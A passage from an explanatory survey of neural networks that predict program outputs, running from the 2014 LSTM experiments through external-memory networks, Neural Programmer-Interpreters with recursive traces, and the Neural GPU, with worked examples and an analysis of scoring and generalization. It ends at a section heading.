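# Neural networks that predict the outcome of program execution, from the LSTM experiments of 2014 to code-reasoning tasks in 2026

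## What it means for a neural network to execute a program

Learning to execute is a machine learning task in which a neural network receives a program's source code and any input it takes, and has to state the program's result without running it. Zaremba and Sutskever named the task in *Learning to Execute* (2014), where they trained a small recurrent network to predict the output of short Python programs. Researchers have since tried most other kinds of network on it. Current language models are good at the task but still make mistakes. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested seven model settings with all tools switched off. The strongest gave the exact final output in 93.0% of 400 cases when the input led to a short run, and in 77.0% when a different input made the same programs run longer.

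An interpreter, the software that runs Python code, gets a program's result right every time with very little computation. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), who introduced *CRUXEval*, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions, do not expect a language model to replace an interpreter on complicated programs. There are still two reasons to want a network that can predict results. One is that much code cannot easily be run. In *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) found most programs on GitHub unusable for their purposes because the programs depend on files, inputs and packages that are hard to obtain. The other reason is scientific. A program's result follows from what its statements do, so a network that could predict the result for every kind of program would have to contain the rules of the language in some form. It is much harder to determine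 whether any particular correct answer is evidence that a network contains those rules.

### One program, run by hand

An example from Zaremba and Sutskever's paper has five lines, numbered here for reference:

```
1  j=8584
2  for x in range(8):
3      j+=920
4  b=(1500+j)
5  print((b+7567))
```

An interpreter executes this program one statement at a time. It keeps track of the program state, which consists of the current values of all the variables and an instruction pointer that marks the statement to execute next. Line 1 stores 8584 in `j`, and the pointer moves to line 2. `range(8)` supplies the numbers 0 to 7 (the count stops short of 8, as Stanford's *Python range() Function* explains), so `x` becomes 0 and the pointer moves to line 3, which raises `j` to 9504. The pointer then returns to line 2, and the loop repeats until it has used all eight numbers and `j` is 15944. Line 4 sets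 `b` to 17444, and line 5 prints 25011.

| Step | Line executed | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | j = 8584 |
| 2 | 2 | j = 8584, x = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | j = 9504, x = 0 |
| 4 | 2 | j = 9504, x = 1 |
| 5 | 3 | j = 10424, x = 1 |
| … | … | … |
| 17 | 3 | j = 15944, x = 7 |
| 18 | 2 | no numbers left, state unchanged |
| 19 | 4 | j = 15944, x = 7, b = 17444 |
| 20 | 5 | prints 25011 |

This record is the execution trace. Liu and colleagues define it by the order in which statements execute and the way variables change from one statement to the next. Research groups format it differently. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) writes each executed line, followed by a dictionary of the local variables. *CWM* (Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, 2025) marks each unchanged variable with an ellipsis and leaves out global variables and effects outside the function. A trace therefore records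 only part of what happens in the machine.

A control flow graph shows the possible routes through a program and can be drawn without running it. Each statement is a node, with an arrow to every statement that can come next. Line 2 above has two arrows, one into the loop and one to line 4. Each time the pointer reaches line 2, the interpreter follows one of them. *Learning to Execute Programs with Instruction Pointer Attention Graph Neural Networks* (Bieber, Sutton and colleagues, 2020) calls this choice a branch decision. Running this program takes nine branch decisions, eight into the loop and one to line 4.

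### The same program as a prediction problem

In output prediction, the network receives the five lines as text and has to produce `25011` without an interpreter. Zaremba and Sutskever's network read one character at a time, with nothing to mark `+` as addition or 7 as the number after 6, so it had to learn this from the training examples. They point out that consistently swapping every character for another would make a program unreadable to a person but wouldn't affect the network's ability to learn the task.

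Nye and colleagues write those examples as a set of triples:

$$D = \{(\pi_i,\ x_i,\ f_i(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the source code of the $i$-th program, $x_i$ is an input, and $f_i(x_i)$ is the result of running that program on that input. The five-line loop takes no input, so its triple reduces to a pair of source code and result. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the correct result more probable, and the test uses programs that were not in the training set.

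Algorithm induction, an older, related task, has the training set $D = \{(x_i,\ f(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}$, where $f$ has no subscript and the source code is absent. Every example uses the same function, say addition, and a network that sees enough pairs such as "29 + 57" and "86" may learn to add. In learning to execute, the programming language stays the same but the function changes from one example to the next, and the network can identify it only from the program's text. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Zaremba and Sutskever also trained networks on programs of the form `print(398345+425098)`, which is addition written as a program.

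The triple gives a tidy way to place the related tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, take a program, an input and the resulting output, and hide one of them. Hiding the output gives output prediction. Hiding the input gives input prediction, where the model has to find an input that makes the program produce a stated output. Hiding the program gives program synthesis from examples, which Zhao and colleagues call induction. (That word invites confusion. In algorithm induction the learned procedure sits in the network's weights; here the model writes it out as code.)

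Output prediction for a deterministic program has one right answer, but input prediction can have many, as one of Gu and colleagues' functions shows. The function strips every "a" from the end of a string, and then every "e" from the end of what remains. For the input "xxxxaaee" the correct output is "xxxxaa", because the string does not end in "a" and the first operation therefore changes nothing. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, answered "xxxx", as if the two operations had happened in the other order. When Gu and colleagues asked it instead for an input that yields "xxxxaa", it answered "xxxxaae", which differs from the original input but is also correct, because the function turns it into "xxxxaa".

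A task can also require predicting a program's state partway through its run. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* includes a loop that runs 1,002 times, and one task is to give the values of three variables after 501 iterations.

In code generation, a language model writes a program from a description in ordinary language. This ability is related to the ability to predict what a program returns, but a good score for writing code is poor evidence that a model can predict execution. Gu and colleagues compared Code Llama with two models built on it, WizardCoder and Phind. Both scored over 20% higher than Code Llama on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, but showed no comparable gain in predicting inputs or outputs. Among models that relied less heavily on GPT-generated training data, those that scored higher on HumanEval also tended to be better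 at these predictions.

### Two kinds of network and what limits them

The network of the 2014 experiments was an LSTM, short for long short-term memory. It reads a sequence one element at a time and carries along a memory vector $c_t$, which it updates at every step:

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g$$

The vector $g$ holds new content, computed from the current character and the network's previous activity. The entries of $f$ and $i$ lie between 0 and 1; $f$ sets how much of the old memory stays, and $i$ sets how much of the new content enters. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Because the update adds to the old memory, the network can learn fairly easily to keep a value for a long time, such as the 8584 from line 1 that is needed again in line 3. The memory vector stays the same size however long the program is.

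To get from a program to an answer, Zaremba and Sutskever used the sequence-to-sequence framework. As Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, describe it for translation, one LSTM reads the whole input and ends with a vector $v$ of fixed size, from which a second LSTM writes the output one symbol at a time. The probability of an output $y_1,\dots,y_{T'}$ is then a product, in which each symbol depends on $v$ and on the symbols before it:

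$$p(y_1,\dots,y_{T'} \mid x_1,\dots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t \mid v, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

An LSTM reads a program once, from left to right, with a fixed amount of memory. It reads `j+=920` on line 3 only once, even though an interpreter executes that line eight times. Zaremba and Sutskever therefore used only programs that can be evaluated this way.

Current language models use the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. In each layer, an operation called attention compares every position in the text with the other positions available to it and takes a weighted sum of their contents. When the model processes the `b` in line 5, it can therefore use line 4 directly instead of relying on a running memory of the text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are short strings of characters, and writes one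 token at a time. Each new token requires one forward pass, which is one trip through all the layers, and is then added to the text used to predict the next token. The original transformer had six layers in the part that reads and six in the part that writes. Later models have more, but each model uses the same number however difficult the question is.

Changing `range(8)` to `range(800)` adds two characters to the program but lengthens its trace from 20 steps to 1,604. An LSTM gets only two more updates of its memory, and a transformer still has the same number of layers. A network could learn a shortcut for this loop, because adding 920 eight hundred times is one multiplication, but many loops have no such shortcut. Writing the answer from left to right does not help either, since the leading digit has to come first and can depend on carries from all the others. Nye and colleagues suspected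 that the fixed number of layers partly explained why large language models did badly when they had to give the output immediately. They let the models first write out intermediate steps in a "scratchpad", so that every written token added another forward pass.

### Scoring an answer

Zaremba and Sutskever measured accuracy per character. Answers in their programs use twelve symbols (the ten digits, the minus sign and a full stop that marks the end), so blind guessing is right 8.3% of the time. One test program starts from 1079 and adds 4729 ten times, which makes 48369. One of their networks gave 48009, which has four of the six characters right, counting the full stop. Under exact match, which accepts an answer only if all of it is right, 48009 is wrong. Even the correct final 9 is weak evidence that the network executed the program, because adding any whole number ten times leaves the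 last digit of 1079 unchanged.

These figures also depend on teacher forcing, in which the network predicts each character from the correct preceding characters instead of the ones it wrote itself. After the network above wrote a mistaken 0 as its third digit, it predicted the fourth from 483, although its own answer so far was 480. Teacher forcing is mainly used to train recurrent networks. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) describes a problem that can arise when a network trained this way has to predict from its own output. Small errors enter that output and compound until it no longer resembles the training data. Zaremba and Sutskever used teacher forcing to measure accuracy as well, and warned that their accuracies would almost surely be lower without it.

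Teacher forcing does not change an exact-match score if the network always writes its most probable character. When every character is right, the network's own text is identical to the supplied text, so an answer that is fully right with teacher forcing is also fully right without it. But exact match is much stricter than per-character accuracy. A network that got each character right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of six-character answers entirely right. Accuracies from 2014 and the 2020s are therefore not directly comparable.

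Later work mostly uses exact match but allows some differences in form. Gu and colleagues insert the model's answer into a Python assertion and run it. A predicted input passes if the function returns the required output for it. Nye and colleagues also report a stricter count, in which a programming problem is solved only if the model is right on all its test inputs.

When a model writes out the execution, researchers can score the trace as well as the output. Trace accuracy requires the executed lines, their order and every recorded state to match the true trace. Liu and colleagues add two measures that give partial credit. Line precision is the share of the model's trace lines that are correct, and line recall is the share of the true trace lines that the model produced. A model can reach the right output with a wrong trace. In the five-line program, for example, no statement uses the value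 of `x`, so a model could write a wrong `x` at every step and still arrive at 25011.

Much of the task's appeal is that a machine can do all this checking. Running the program once gives the correct answer, and examples are easy to produce. Gu and colleagues generated 102,000 functions, then filtered them and kept 800. Researchers can also set the difficulty, as Zaremba and Sutskever did by varying the length of the integers in the program and the number of times the operations combine, which they called nesting. The task also demands long chains of dependent steps, where one error can spoil the steps that follow. Bieber and colleagues note that real programs can take thousands or even millions of steps. They assigned each program $x$ a complexity $c(x)$, trained only on programs with $c(x) \leq C$, and tested only on programs above that threshold. Success on the more complex programs is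 systematic generalization, and it is better evidence that a network has learned what the statements do than a high score on programs of the size it trained on.

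## 2014: an LSTM learns to print the output of small Python programs

Zaremba and Sutskever wanted to know what an LSTM can learn to compute from examples alone. They chose short programs because researchers had traditionally considered them too complex for neural networks. In October 2014, they reported that the trained networks' answers were far better than guesses, and that performance depended heavily on the order of easy and hard examples during training.

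### Generating the programs

A generator built the programs from six operations: addition, subtraction, multiplication, variable assignment, if-statements and for-loops. Two settings, length and nesting, controlled the difficulty. At length 4 the generator drew integers uniformly from 1 to 10,000, and at nesting 2 it combined two operations.

The generator keeps a stack of finished pieces, each consisting of some code and its value. At every step it picks an operation at random. For each operand it then either draws a new integer or, on the flip of a coin, takes a piece from the stack. One of the programs with nesting 2 came out as follows:

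```
print((8*(5051-648)))
```

The generator first picked subtraction, drew 5051 and 648, and stored `(5051-648)` with its value, 4403. It then picked multiplication, drew 8 as one factor and used the stored expression as the other, giving 35224. Because the generator computes the value as it builds the code, every program comes with its correct answer. A hash of each program's text determines whether the program goes into the training, validation or test set, so the same program never appears in two sets.

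An LSTM reads a program once, so its computation grows in proportion to the program's length. Zaremba and Sutskever left out operations that would need more than that. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by the school method takes 16 single-digit products, and multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 36, so the work grows faster than the text. Zaremba and Sutskever therefore kept one factor of every multiplication between 1 and four times the length setting, or at most 16 for four-digit numbers. They applied the same limit to the number of times a loop repeats, because repeatedly adding the same number is multiplication. They allowed several loops in a row but not nested loops, which can perform multiplication in general. Each program takes no input and ends by printing one integer.

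### The network

The LSTM had two layers of 400 memory cells each. The memory vector $c_t$ stays inside its layer. What the layer passes on is a second vector:

$$h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The entries of $o$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of each memory cell the layer outputs. The second layer takes the first layer's $h_t$ as input, and the network predicts the next character from the second layer's $h_t$. In each layer, the vectors $i$, $f$, $o$ and $g$ have 400 entries each, and every entry depends on 800 numbers, 400 from the layer below and 400 from the layer's own previous output. That makes 4 × 400 × 800 = 1.28 million weights per layer, and the whole network had about 2.5 million. This count suggests that a single LSTM network both read the program and wrote the output, whereas Sutskever's translation system used a second LSTM to write the output.

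Zaremba and Sutskever printed one program with its characters scrambled to show how ordinary Python looks to an untrained network. Its last line reads `y2vxdddsepnimcbvubkomhrpliibtwztbljipcc`, and the correct answer is `hkhpg`. A person can see little except that the first and third characters of the answer are the same.

Training processed the text in segments of 50 characters. The network kept its memory from one segment to the next, but each weight update took only one segment into account, and a program and its answer could fall in different segments. Some programs with six-digit numbers and nesting 3 are more than 100 characters long, so training could not directly connect an error in the answer to how the network had stored the first lines.

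### Four training orders

Presenting examples in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard, is known as curriculum learning. Zaremba and Sutskever compared four ways of preparing a network for programs of length $a$ and nesting $b$:

- The baseline order has no curriculum. Every training program has length $a$ and nesting $b$, exactly like the test programs.
- The naive order, which follows work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues from 2009, begins with length 1 and nesting 1. Whenever progress stops, the length goes up by one. When the length reaches $a$, nesting goes up by one and the length returns to 1.
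- The mixed order picks a length between 1 and $a$ and a nesting between 1 and $b$ at random for every program, from the first day of training to the last.
- The combined order takes each program from either the naive or the mixed order, so that the network works through the levels but always sees some hard programs as well.

With length 4 and nesting 3, the naive order has twelve stages, and only the last is as difficult as the test. In the mixed order, one program in twelve is at full difficulty throughout training.

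On program evaluation, the combined order gave the highest accuracy at every tested length and nesting. Surprisingly, the naive order sometimes did worse than the baseline, even though it starts with easy examples. Longer integers and deeper nesting lowered accuracy under both the baseline and the combined order. On the simpler task of adding two nine-digit numbers, the combined order reached 99% accuracy, far above the naive order.

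### Memorizing digits

A third task involved no arithmetic. The network read a sequence of 5 to 65 digits and then had to reproduce it. Sixty-five digits contain about 216 bits and the network had 800 memory cells, so a lack of storage was probably not the main obstacle, though the network still had to learn how to use that storage.

Two changes to the input made this easier. The first, which Sutskever had already used for translation, was to reverse it, so that the network reads 987654321 and writes 123456789. Without reversal, each of the nine digits has to stay in memory for nine steps. With reversal, the 1 stays for one step, the 2 for three, and so on up to 17 for the 9. The average is still nine steps, but the network can learn the short waits first. The second change was to give the input twice, as `123456789;123456789`. The repetition adds no information, but the network can use it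 to correct what it missed on the first reading. Reversing and doubling together worked best.

On this task the combined order did not always beat the mixed one. Both were always better than the baseline and the naive order.

### Why harder examples might help early

Zaremba and Sutskever's explanation, the hidden state allocation hypothesis, is that a network trained only on adding five-digit numbers will probably spread those five digits over all its memory cells. When six-digit numbers arrive, it has to compress the old arrangement to make room, and this may be hard to learn. If training includes a few long numbers from the start, the network doesn't use its whole memory for the short ones, so it has less to rearrange later.

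This fits the results, but Zaremba and Sutskever did not examine the memory cells to check it. Collier and Beel (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Syllabuses for Curriculum Learning*, tested a consequence of it with LSTMs on three other tasks: copying a sequence, copying it several times, and recalling which item followed a given one. They compared a version of the combined order, in which 20% of examples came from all levels, to an order that added 10% from earlier levels only. The combined order reached a lower error on all three tasks, so seeing harder examples early seems to help.

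Their experiments suggest that forgetting is another reason for the naive order's weakness. On the copying task, a network trained in the naive order made progress towards the hardest level but did barely better than chance on a mixture of all levels. In the 2014 experiments, the naive order went back to one-digit numbers each time nesting increased, so a network could have lost some of its skill with long numbers at each return. This would hurt the naive order even if rearranging memory were easy.

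The need for a curriculum depends on the task. Collier and Beel found that networks learned plain copying fastest when trained only on the hardest examples, but did not learn repeated copying that way in the time available. The order of the training examples had little effect on how well the networks handled sequences longer than those in training.

In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) revisited nine-digit addition and used an algorithm to choose the lengths. It favoured lengths on which the network's accuracy was changing fastest in either direction, so it also returned to those the network was forgetting. The best versions beat the combined order of Zaremba and Sutskever, who had written that they did not know the best curriculum. Choosing lengths uniformly at random, much like the mixed order, was also "surprisingly efficient".

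Training order still matters for recurrent networks with a memory of fixed size. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026), a two-layer network scored 2.1% (chance level) on a recall task after ordinary training. The same design scored 100% after a curriculum based on the distance over which it had to remember. The design could therefore represent the solution, but ordinary training did not produce it.

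### Right characters and right answers

If some characters were much more common than others, a network could beat the 8.3% accuracy of blind guessing just by exploiting that. To make sure that their networks were not merely doing this, Zaremba and Sutskever checked the output of 10,000 programs with length 4 and nesting 1. The character 1 made up 12.7% of the output and 20.3% of first characters, and the networks' accuracy was well above both figures.

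A larger problem is that a mostly correct answer can come from hardly any execution. The program that adds 4729 ten times, from the appendix to their paper, is a good example:

```
e=1079
for x in range(10):e+=4729
print(e)
```

The correct result is 48369, and all four networks got it wrong:

| Training order | Answer | Correct characters (of 6, with the full stop) | Distance from 48369 |
|---|---|---|---|
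| Baseline | 48017 | 3 | 352 |
| Naive | 48011 | 3 | 358 |
| Mixed | 48101 | 3 | 268 |
| Combined | 48009 | 4 | 360 |

The combined order gets the most characters right, but its answer is the furthest from the true value. Its four correct characters are the easy ones. Rounding gives the leading 48, since 1000 plus ten times 4700 is 48000. The final 9 is the last digit of 1079, and the remaining character is the full stop. The 3 and the 6, which need more exact arithmetic, are both wrong.

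The other nine examples with this length and nesting are similar. Across all ten, the network trained in the combined order predicted 47 of 55 characters correctly, or 85%, but got only four of the ten answers entirely right. Two of those four programs only require copying a number, as in `print(6652)`.

Copying explains much of the networks' success across the appendix, which has 60 example programs at two lengths and three levels of nesting. In 14 of them, the answer is already written in the program, either because the program only prints a number or because an if-statement selects one. One of the 14 has a loop that changes the variable `d` eight times, and all four networks got it right. The loop doesn't affect the output, because the last line is `print((d if 5935<4845 else 3043))`, which always prints 3043 since 5935 is not less than 4845.

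The other 46 programs require a calculation. The appendix also has 20 additions of two numbers, half of them at length 6 and half at length 8. Counting only answers that are right in full, which removes any help from teacher forcing, gives a very uneven picture:

| Training order | Answer stands in the program (of 14) | Answer needs calculation (of 46) | Addition task (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 | 2 | 0 |
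| Naive | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed | 13 | 3 | 15 |
| Combined | 13 | 4 | 20 |

Repeating the last number in the program would have given the right answer in 12 of the 14 cases in the first column. The networks probably did somewhat more than this, because three of them correctly gave 151108 for `print((151108 if 289653>33296 else 564130))`, where the last number is wrong. A network also has to tell these programs apart from those that require arithmetic. The sample is small, and Zaremba and Sutskever do not explain how they chose it, so the differences between the rows of the middle column mean little. But even under the best training order, only four of 46 calculations were correct, which is far too few to count as executing programs reliably.

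### The 99% on nine-digit addition

The networks did much better on addition. Zaremba and Sutskever included it because people know how hard it is to add two numbers, but find it hard to judge whether a score such as 50% on random programs is impressive. The network trained in the combined order made no mistakes in the 20 printed examples. The baseline network typically got the first few digits right and the later ones wrong. For 49173072 + 46963478, which is 96136550, it gave 96129999.

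The 99% accuracy is still measured per character. The sum of two nine-digit numbers has nine or ten digits, plus the full stop. If each character is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, about 90% of the sums are entirely correct. The share would be higher if errors clustered in the same answers.

Teacher forcing also helps with carrying, the hardest part of addition. In 399999 + 200001 = 600000, the carry from the last column passes through four columns of 9 + 0 to reach the first digit. A network that missed this carry would begin with 5 instead of 6 and, if fed its own predictions, would probably continue with 9s. Under teacher forcing, it receives the correct 6 before it predicts the second digit. Since 3 + 2 is 5, the 6 shows that there was a carry from the second column, so the second digit must be 0. The network may then get only one digit wrong instead of five.

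Zaremba and Sutskever warned that imperfect scores could "heavily rely on memorization". A network might, for example, memorize the sums of all pairs of two-digit numbers, split longer numbers into two-digit blocks, and add the matching blocks without carrying between them. On random eight-digit numbers, this method would get about 79% of the digits right but only about one in eight sums entirely right.

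A model could get 99% of digits right with a shortcut that doesn't handle long carries. In a long sum of random digits, a carry enters a column about half the time, so an adder that ignores carries gets about half the digits right. A carry from further right can only pass through a column whose two digits add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten. An adder that checks one column to the right for a carry is wrong on about 5% of digits, and one that checks two columns is wrong on about 0.5%. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, a blog post on very small adders, also gives 99.5% accuracy for a hand-designed method that fails only when three carries come in a row.

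### Longer numbers

Zaremba and Sutskever did not test their networks for systematic generalization. The training and test programs differed, but the same generator produced both with the same settings, so a rule that worked only for numbers of a certain length would have scored as well as a general one. They wrote that they did not know how far the learned procedure was from the correct one, and left the test for later.

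Zaremba's doctoral dissertation, *Learning Algorithms from Data* (2016), reports that the networks failed at addition and at memorizing digits when the numbers or sequences were longer than those in training. He concluded that for addition they had "learned an incorrect function". He suggested that they might have learned a rule such as "adding 100 to a number raises only the third digit from the right", which is usually true but fails when that digit is a 9.

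Zaremba also considered the more favourable possibility that a network has learned almost the right procedure and makes occasional mistakes. If so, averaging several models should cancel out the mistakes and produce perfect answers, but it did not. He expected larger networks to score better only because they could memorize more, and argued that the learning methods themselves had to change. His next step was to give networks an external memory and control over how they read their input.

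Far smaller networks can now do this kind of addition. In 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest possible transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 unseen examples. Their transformers had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, compared with the LSTM's 2.5 million, and other people have since found smaller ones. This supports Zaremba's view that the 2014 networks were not limited by their size. But the target is again 99% accuracy on numbers of a fixed length, and a network could reach it while mishandling rare carries or longer numbers.

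## 2014 to 2018: networks with external memory, repeated layers and call stacks

The LSTM of 2014 had 800 memory cells however long the program was, and it updated them once per character. Between 2014 and 2018, several groups built networks with more memory, more steps of computation, or both. They tested these networks mostly on algorithm induction tasks such as copying, sorting and addition, in which the network gets no source code. A simple way to check whether a network has learned the procedure in these tasks is to give it inputs much longer than any in training.

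### What a recurrent network can represent

In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks are Turing complete, which means that for any computation a computer can perform, a recurrent network with the right weights can perform it too. Their proof simulates a machine with two stacks, which are lists where only the top item is accessible. One neuron can hold a whole stack as the digits of a single number. In decimal, the stack 3, 1, 4 could be 0.314. To put a 2 on top, the network divides by ten and adds 0.2, which gives 0.2314. To remove the 2, it subtracts 0.2 and multiplies by ten.

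*Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that the proof assumes neurons with unlimited precision and a network that can run for any number of steps. Neither condition holds for a network like Zaremba and Sutskever's. A standard 32-bit number has room for about seven decimal digits, so a neuron could hold a stack of about seven items, and their LSTM took one step per character instead of as many as the program required. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that full Turing completeness also brings in the halting problem, so no algorithm can determine for every such network whether it will ever stop.

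The proof constructs the weights by hand and doesn't show that training would find them. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) cited the theorem with the proviso "*if* properly wired", and set out to build a network that could learn good weights more easily.

### A memory that the network can read and write

A Neural Turing Machine consists of a controller, which is an ordinary neural network, and a memory matrix $M_t$ with $N$ rows. For the copying experiments below, the memory had 128 rows of 20 numbers. To read, the controller gives each row $i$ a weight $w_t(i)$ between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1, and receives the weighted sum of the rows:

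$$r_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, M_t(i)$$

A weight of 1 on row 5 returns row 5, and weights of 0.5 on rows 5 and 6 return the average of the two rows. A normal computer never averages the contents of two addresses when it reads memory. Graves and colleagues allow it because training works by small adjustments, and a small change in the weights then makes a small change in what the controller reads.

Writing combines an erase vector $e_t$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, with an add vector $a_t$:

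$$M_t(i) = M_{t-1}(i) \odot \left[1 - w_t(i)\, e_t\right] + w_t(i)\, a_t$$

If a row's weight and all entries of $e_t$ are close to 1, the new content replaces the old. A row with weight 0 does not change.

The controller can choose the weights by content, producing a vector and favouring the rows most similar to it. It can also shift the previous weights by one or more rows, which lets it step through the memory in order. Shifting tends to blur the weights. Suppose the controller needs to stay on one row but puts only 0.8 on staying and 0.1 on moving in each direction. After 20 such steps, only about 0.2 of the weight is still on the original row. The network therefore also learns to sharpen the weights by raising each one to a power and rescaling. Squaring turns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 into about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015.

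In the copy task, the network read a sequence of random eight-bit vectors, up to 20 in training, and then had to reproduce it. The Neural Turing Machine learned the task much faster than an LSTM. The LSTM's copies quickly got worse beyond length 20, while the Neural Turing Machine copied 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At length 120 it duplicated one vector, which pushed all the later ones back by one place.

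Graves and colleagues also examined which memory rows the network used. The network wrote each vector to the next row, jumped back to the start, and read the rows in the same order. This is how a programmer would copy a list, and it is better evidence of a learned algorithm than the score alone. Another version of the task asked for up to ten copies of a sequence, followed by an end marker. When the network had to make more copies than in training, it kept copying fairly accurately but had trouble counting, and wrote the end marker after every copy beyond the eleventh.

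Yang and Rush (2016) noted in *Lie-Access Neural Turing Machines* that the blurred shift generally has no exact inverse, so a step back may not undo a step forward. Yang (2016) proposed an alternative in *Lie Access Neural Turing Machine* that gives every stored vector an address in the plane. The controller moves by adding a pair of numbers to its current position, and it can always return by subtracting them. It reads by averaging the stored vectors, giving the most weight to those near its position.

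Yang trained this network to add numbers of 2 to 16 digits. On numbers of 17 to 32 digits, it got 99% of sums entirely right, compared with 6% for an LSTM with about a hundred times as many parameters. At four times the training length, it got only 2% right. When the weights fell off exponentially with distance instead of by the inverse square, the network got no sums right at double the training length.

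### Training on traces, with a call stack

All of these networks learned from inputs and final answers. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained theirs on execution traces, which give the correct next action at every step. The "programs" in their network are learned vectors, not source code, so this is still algorithm induction. At each step an LSTM computes

$$h_t = f_{\text{lstm}}(s_t,\ p_t,\ h_{t-1})$$

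where $p_t$ is the vector of the current program and $s_t$ encodes the program's arguments and whatever its pointers are pointing at. From $h_t$ the network predicts which program to call next, with which arguments, and whether the current program has finished. A call puts the caller's LSTM state on a stack, and the caller resumes from that state when the called program ends. Reed and de Freitas built the stack into the system. The network has to learn when to call a program and when to return.

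Their example is 96 + 125. The digits are on a scratch pad with one row for each number, one for carries and one for the answer. Each row has a pointer that starts in the rightmost column. The program ADD calls ADD1, which handles one column. For 6 and 5, ADD1 writes 1 in the answer row and calls CARRY, which writes a 1 in the next column of the carry row. ADD then calls LSHIFT to move all four pointers left. In the next column, 9, 2 and the carry make 12, so ADD1 writes 2 and carries again. In the last column, 1 and the carry make 2, so ADD1 writes 2 and the answer is 221.

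The Neural Programmer-Interpreter trained on 1,216 traces of bubble sort on arrays of 2 to 20 numbers and learned to sort arrays of up to about 60. Beyond that length, its pointers swept across the array the wrong number of times. An LSTM trained on the same number of examples without the traces failed beyond length 25. After training on additions of numbers with up to 20 digits, the Neural Programmer-Interpreter made no errors at any length Reed and de Freitas tried, up to 3,000 digits.

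Much of the success on addition may come from how the scratch pad lays out the problem. Reed and de Freitas also gave an LSTM the two numbers in reverse, one column at a time, and had it write each digit of the answer immediately. This LSTM had no call stack and no traces, but it generalized to numbers of just over 2,000 digits. When it had to read all the digits before answering, it barely generalized beyond five digits.

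### Recursion and a proof of correctness

Even when trained on traces, a network can learn behavior that only works for inputs of a certain length. In the original traces, ADD loops through all the columns, and its LSTM state carries over from one column to the next. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) changed the traces so that ADD handles one column and then calls itself on the rest. Since every call starts with the LSTM state at zero, the network begins the 3,000th column in the same state as the first.

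They trained the same type of network on both kinds of trace, using the same problems, and tested it on 30 random arrays of each length:

| Task | Training data | Test length | Correct with original traces | Correct with recursive traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort | 100 traces, up to length 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 100% |
| Bubble sort | 100 traces, up to length 2 | 90 | 0% | 100% |
| Quicksort | 4 traces, length 5 | 11 | 73.3% | 100% |
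| Quicksort | 4 traces, length 5 | 70 | 0% | 100% |

The network could clearly represent a sorting procedure that works at these lengths, since it learned one from the recursive traces, but training on the original traces did not produce one. Bubble sort needed all three of its repeated parts to be recursive. With only one recursive part, the network sorted 23% of arrays of length 3 and none of length 8.

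On addition, both versions were right on every length tested, up to 5,000 digits, but only the recursive one allowed a proof that it would always be right. A single call of the recursive ADD never involves more than two neighbouring columns, so only finitely many situations can arise within a call. Let $V$ be the set of these situations, $M$ the trained network and $P$ the correct program. If

$$M(i) = P(i) \quad \text{for all } i \in V,$$

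then the network takes the right next step in every possible situation, and so adds numbers of any length correctly. For addition, 20,181 problems cover all of $V$. For quicksort, one well-chosen array of ten numbers is enough. Cai and colleagues ran their trained networks on these problems, and every step was correct.

No test on random examples can give such a guarantee. But the proof relies on a scratch pad and a stack that work exactly, and the number of cases becomes unmanageable for inputs such as images of handwritten digits. Someone who already knows the algorithm must also write out its traces in recursive form. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) removed the need for traces. Its network learns by searching over possible calls and needs only a test of whether each program has finished correctly, though people still specify which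 programs it should learn.

### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, went back to learning from inputs and answers, but let the amount of computation grow with the input. Their Neural GPU writes an input of $n$ symbols into a grid of cells, 4 wide and $n$ long, with 24 numbers in each cell. It then updates the whole grid $n$ times. In simplified form, each of its two layers changes the grid $s$ as follows:

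$$s' = u \odot s + (1-u) \odot \tanh\left(U * (r \odot s) + B\right)$$

The operation $*$ is a convolution, which uses the weights $U$ to compute new content for each cell from that cell and its immediate neighbours. The entries of $u$ set how much old content a cell keeps, and those of $r$ set how much of it feeds into the new content. $B$ is a learned constant. Because the weights are the same at every position and every step, the network uses the same set of about 30,000 parameters for inputs of any length.

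Doubling the input length $n$ doubles both the number of cells and the number of updates, so the total work grows with $n^2$. That is enough to multiply long numbers, an operation that Zaremba and Sutskever had left out of their programs.

Kaiser and Sutskever trained networks on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and scored answers by exact match. The Neural GPU scored 100% on both addition and multiplication of 2,000-bit numbers. An LSTM with attention got 73% of 25-bit sums and no 100-bit sums right, and it did not learn to multiply 20-bit numbers. The Neural GPU results are the best of 729 training runs with different settings and random starting weights, and only a few of those runs produced a network that worked at 2,000 bits.

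### One long carry

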